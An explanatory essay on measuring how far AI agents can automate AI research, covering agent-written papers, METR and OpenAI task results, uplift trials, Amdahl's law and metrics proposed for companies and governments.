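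Bradley's objection treats taste and creativity together, but the agents' results here differed on the two. Originality got the highest mark in the table, while the choice of data and the reasoning from weak results drew the harshest criticism. However, Kirgis and colleagues say the agents lacked creativity, meaning that they couldn't find new approaches after the first ones failed. Some co-authors instead blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The cause matters for forecasting because developers might fix premature conclusions with better training or a better scaffold, while nobody knows how to train for deep originality.

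A second AI agent reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the experts' complaints. The first agent responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. If AI reviewers can recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, and research would become partly checkable. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewer the human authors' papers would help show whether it can tell good research from bad.

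Two rejections are not much evidence on their own. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would be good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If that was right for each paper and the results were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. The detailed logs are more informative, because similar mistakes appeared in both runs. They also appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so OpenClaw is a less likely explanation. GPT-5.6 did find a dataset with real changes over time, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing.

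The reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. This could have lowered the scores, but it does not explain why an AI reviewer made the same criticisms. The lack of a human baseline is harder to dismiss. No researcher attempted either question in six days, and the original authors took months. The study shows that the agents missed the standard of a top conference, but not that they did worse than a person would have in the same time. The core team is also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which it discloses as a possible bias.

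Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further rounds with newer models, which would show whether results on shadow evaluations improve as quickly as benchmark scores.

### Judging arguments and designing tests

An organisation can also give models the kind of work its own staff do, as Epoch AI did with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff know from experience what a useful result looks like. One of the new tasks in November's update by Kinniment and colleagues required models to design AI evaluations, and METR used its own researchers as judges.

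METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar is presumably lower than real usefulness. These ratings show improvement on a task that no program can grade, which counts against the idea that progress is confined to checkable work. But they can't be extrapolated like a time horizon, because nobody knows how far apart the ratings are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

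In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This skill matters for AI research because researchers also have to judge arguments that have no answer key. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, when testing whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research.

Models' weakness at designing evaluations could matter more than their weakness at philosophy. A good evaluation turns a vague aim into something developers can measure and train on. If models could write reliable tests for new kinds of work, more open-ended research tasks would become checkable, and developers could train models on them with reinforcement learning. Otherwise, people would have to keep writing the tests.

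The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's internal data on a similar job. In the company's November study, agents succeeded in 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. They succeeded more often at monitoring training runs (79%) and answering technical questions (72%).

But the lowest rate OpenAI highlights, 25%, is for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A program can test much of that code for speed and correctness, so easy checking does not guarantee success. The size of the codebase or how much an agent must know about the company's systems may matter as much. Researchers also choose which jobs to give to agents, and may hand over harder ones as the models improve.

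OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and those working on post-training and safety credit people with all of them. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought their own judgment about which ideas deserved attention was still better than Codex's, but was not at all sure this would last. These are recollections from people with an interest in the answer, though the exceptions in pre-training are notable because Bradley expected few such contributions.

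### People working with better models

AI can speed up research without doing it alone, and the gain in people's speed or output is called uplift. The obvious way to measure uplift is to have some people work with AI and others without. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. When it tried again from August 2025, many developers refused to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) concludes that the new data is unreliable and probably understates the speed-up, because the sample left out people who would not give up AI. METR also had trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once.

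METR's newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

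This compares two models, so it does not measure the total benefit of AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, and the two gains multiply, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The pilot did not measure the 1.5 figure.

The ratio also depends on the shape of the progress curve. If the Opus 4.6 group did nearly all of its useful work in the first five hours, a slightly better script from the other group would be enough to "save" three hours. METR counted hours of active human work, which may differ from elapsed time when an agent runs by itself.

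Still, the design connects benchmark scores to a more useful measure, how much faster people work. Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 53.4% to 80.0%, and people finished this task in a little over half the time. Similar comparisons for several pairs of models would show how much uplift a given rise in scores usually brings. This pilot cannot show whether the gain extends to open-ended research, because the running time of a script is easy to check. A better test would use a vaguer task and have experts judge the results without knowing which model people had used.

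### Amdahl's law

Speeding up part of a project enormously can speed up the whole project much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast. That part now takes 0.8 days, but the other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up only half of the work by the same factor, the project takes 50.5 days and is about twice as fast.

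Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the general formula. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

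Once AI is about ten times as fast at its part of research, the share of research it does usually matters more than any further gain in speed. That share is very uncertain. One reader of Clark's essay guessed that the best researchers spend 20% of their time carrying out experiments and 80% choosing them, which would put research in the top row. Clark describes most progress as coming from routine engineering, which suggests one of the lower rows.

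Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use Amdahl's law to argue that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold gain elsewhere would bring only a small overall speed-up. The size of the overall speed-up depends on how much of the work is accelerated. Speeding up just over half of the work a hundredfold would double the overall pace, and a doubling sustained for years would matter a great deal.

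The main counterargument is that the slow share may shrink. As Bradley pointed out, the formula treats *p* as fixed, but better models can take over work that used to need people. If AI's share rises from 80% to 90%, the speed-up rises from 4.8 to 9.2. Models can also shorten the slow part without taking it over. Halving the remaining 20 days of the example project gives a speed-up of 9.3. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, so AI may also be able to reduce the wait for experiments.

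The slow share may not keep shrinking. Kapoor and Narayanan expect some bottlenecks to become visible only after others disappear. Their example is high-quality reinforcement learning environments, whose importance was not clear in advance. OpenAI's 29% success rate suggests that agents are not yet good at making such environments.

If the whole process is observed to go *S* times as fast, the part that AI has not accelerated was at most 1/*S* of the original work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar argument from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests has roughly doubled. Davidson takes this as evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power already prevents extra research labour from helping much.

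If AI caused the whole doubling, the slow share was at most half. It could still be 20%, which would cap any speed-up at five times until the share changed. Davidson likewise thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and that some better algorithms might emerge only from larger training runs.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with larger bottlenecks. The Russian article reports that agents' working time had grown elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. But frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, and research done with agents in October may not reach a finished model for months, so the full effect may not have shown up yet.

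### What companies could measure

Applying Amdahl's law requires knowing what share of researchers' work AI speeds up, which no benchmark measures. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects, several of which would help estimate this share. The most direct is how researchers spend their time. Suppose coding falls from half of their week to a tenth. Research has probably sped up if they use the freed time to choose and interpret more experiments, but it may not have if they spend it correcting the agents' work.

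Three other measures are easier for a company to collect: the number of researchers, how it divides its computing power among uses, and the capital share of its research spending. If AI were replacing researchers, the capital share should rise while headcount stayed level or fell. But the capital share could also rise because chips had become more expensive, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together.

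They also suggest recording how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. They intend this mainly to track human oversight, but it also bears on Bradley's objection. If a company let models choose which research directions got its largest training runs, and the results held up, that would be much better evidence of research taste than another high score on CORE-Bench.

Staff surveys are easy to run, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The companies and their tools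 differ, but a sevenfold gap between the answers is a good reason to prefer randomized trials. Chan and colleagues also propose such trials, despite the extra effort.

Companies are unlikely to publish all of this, because some of the figures would help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for compute use, capital share and high-stakes decisions, and perhaps release only totals for the whole industry.
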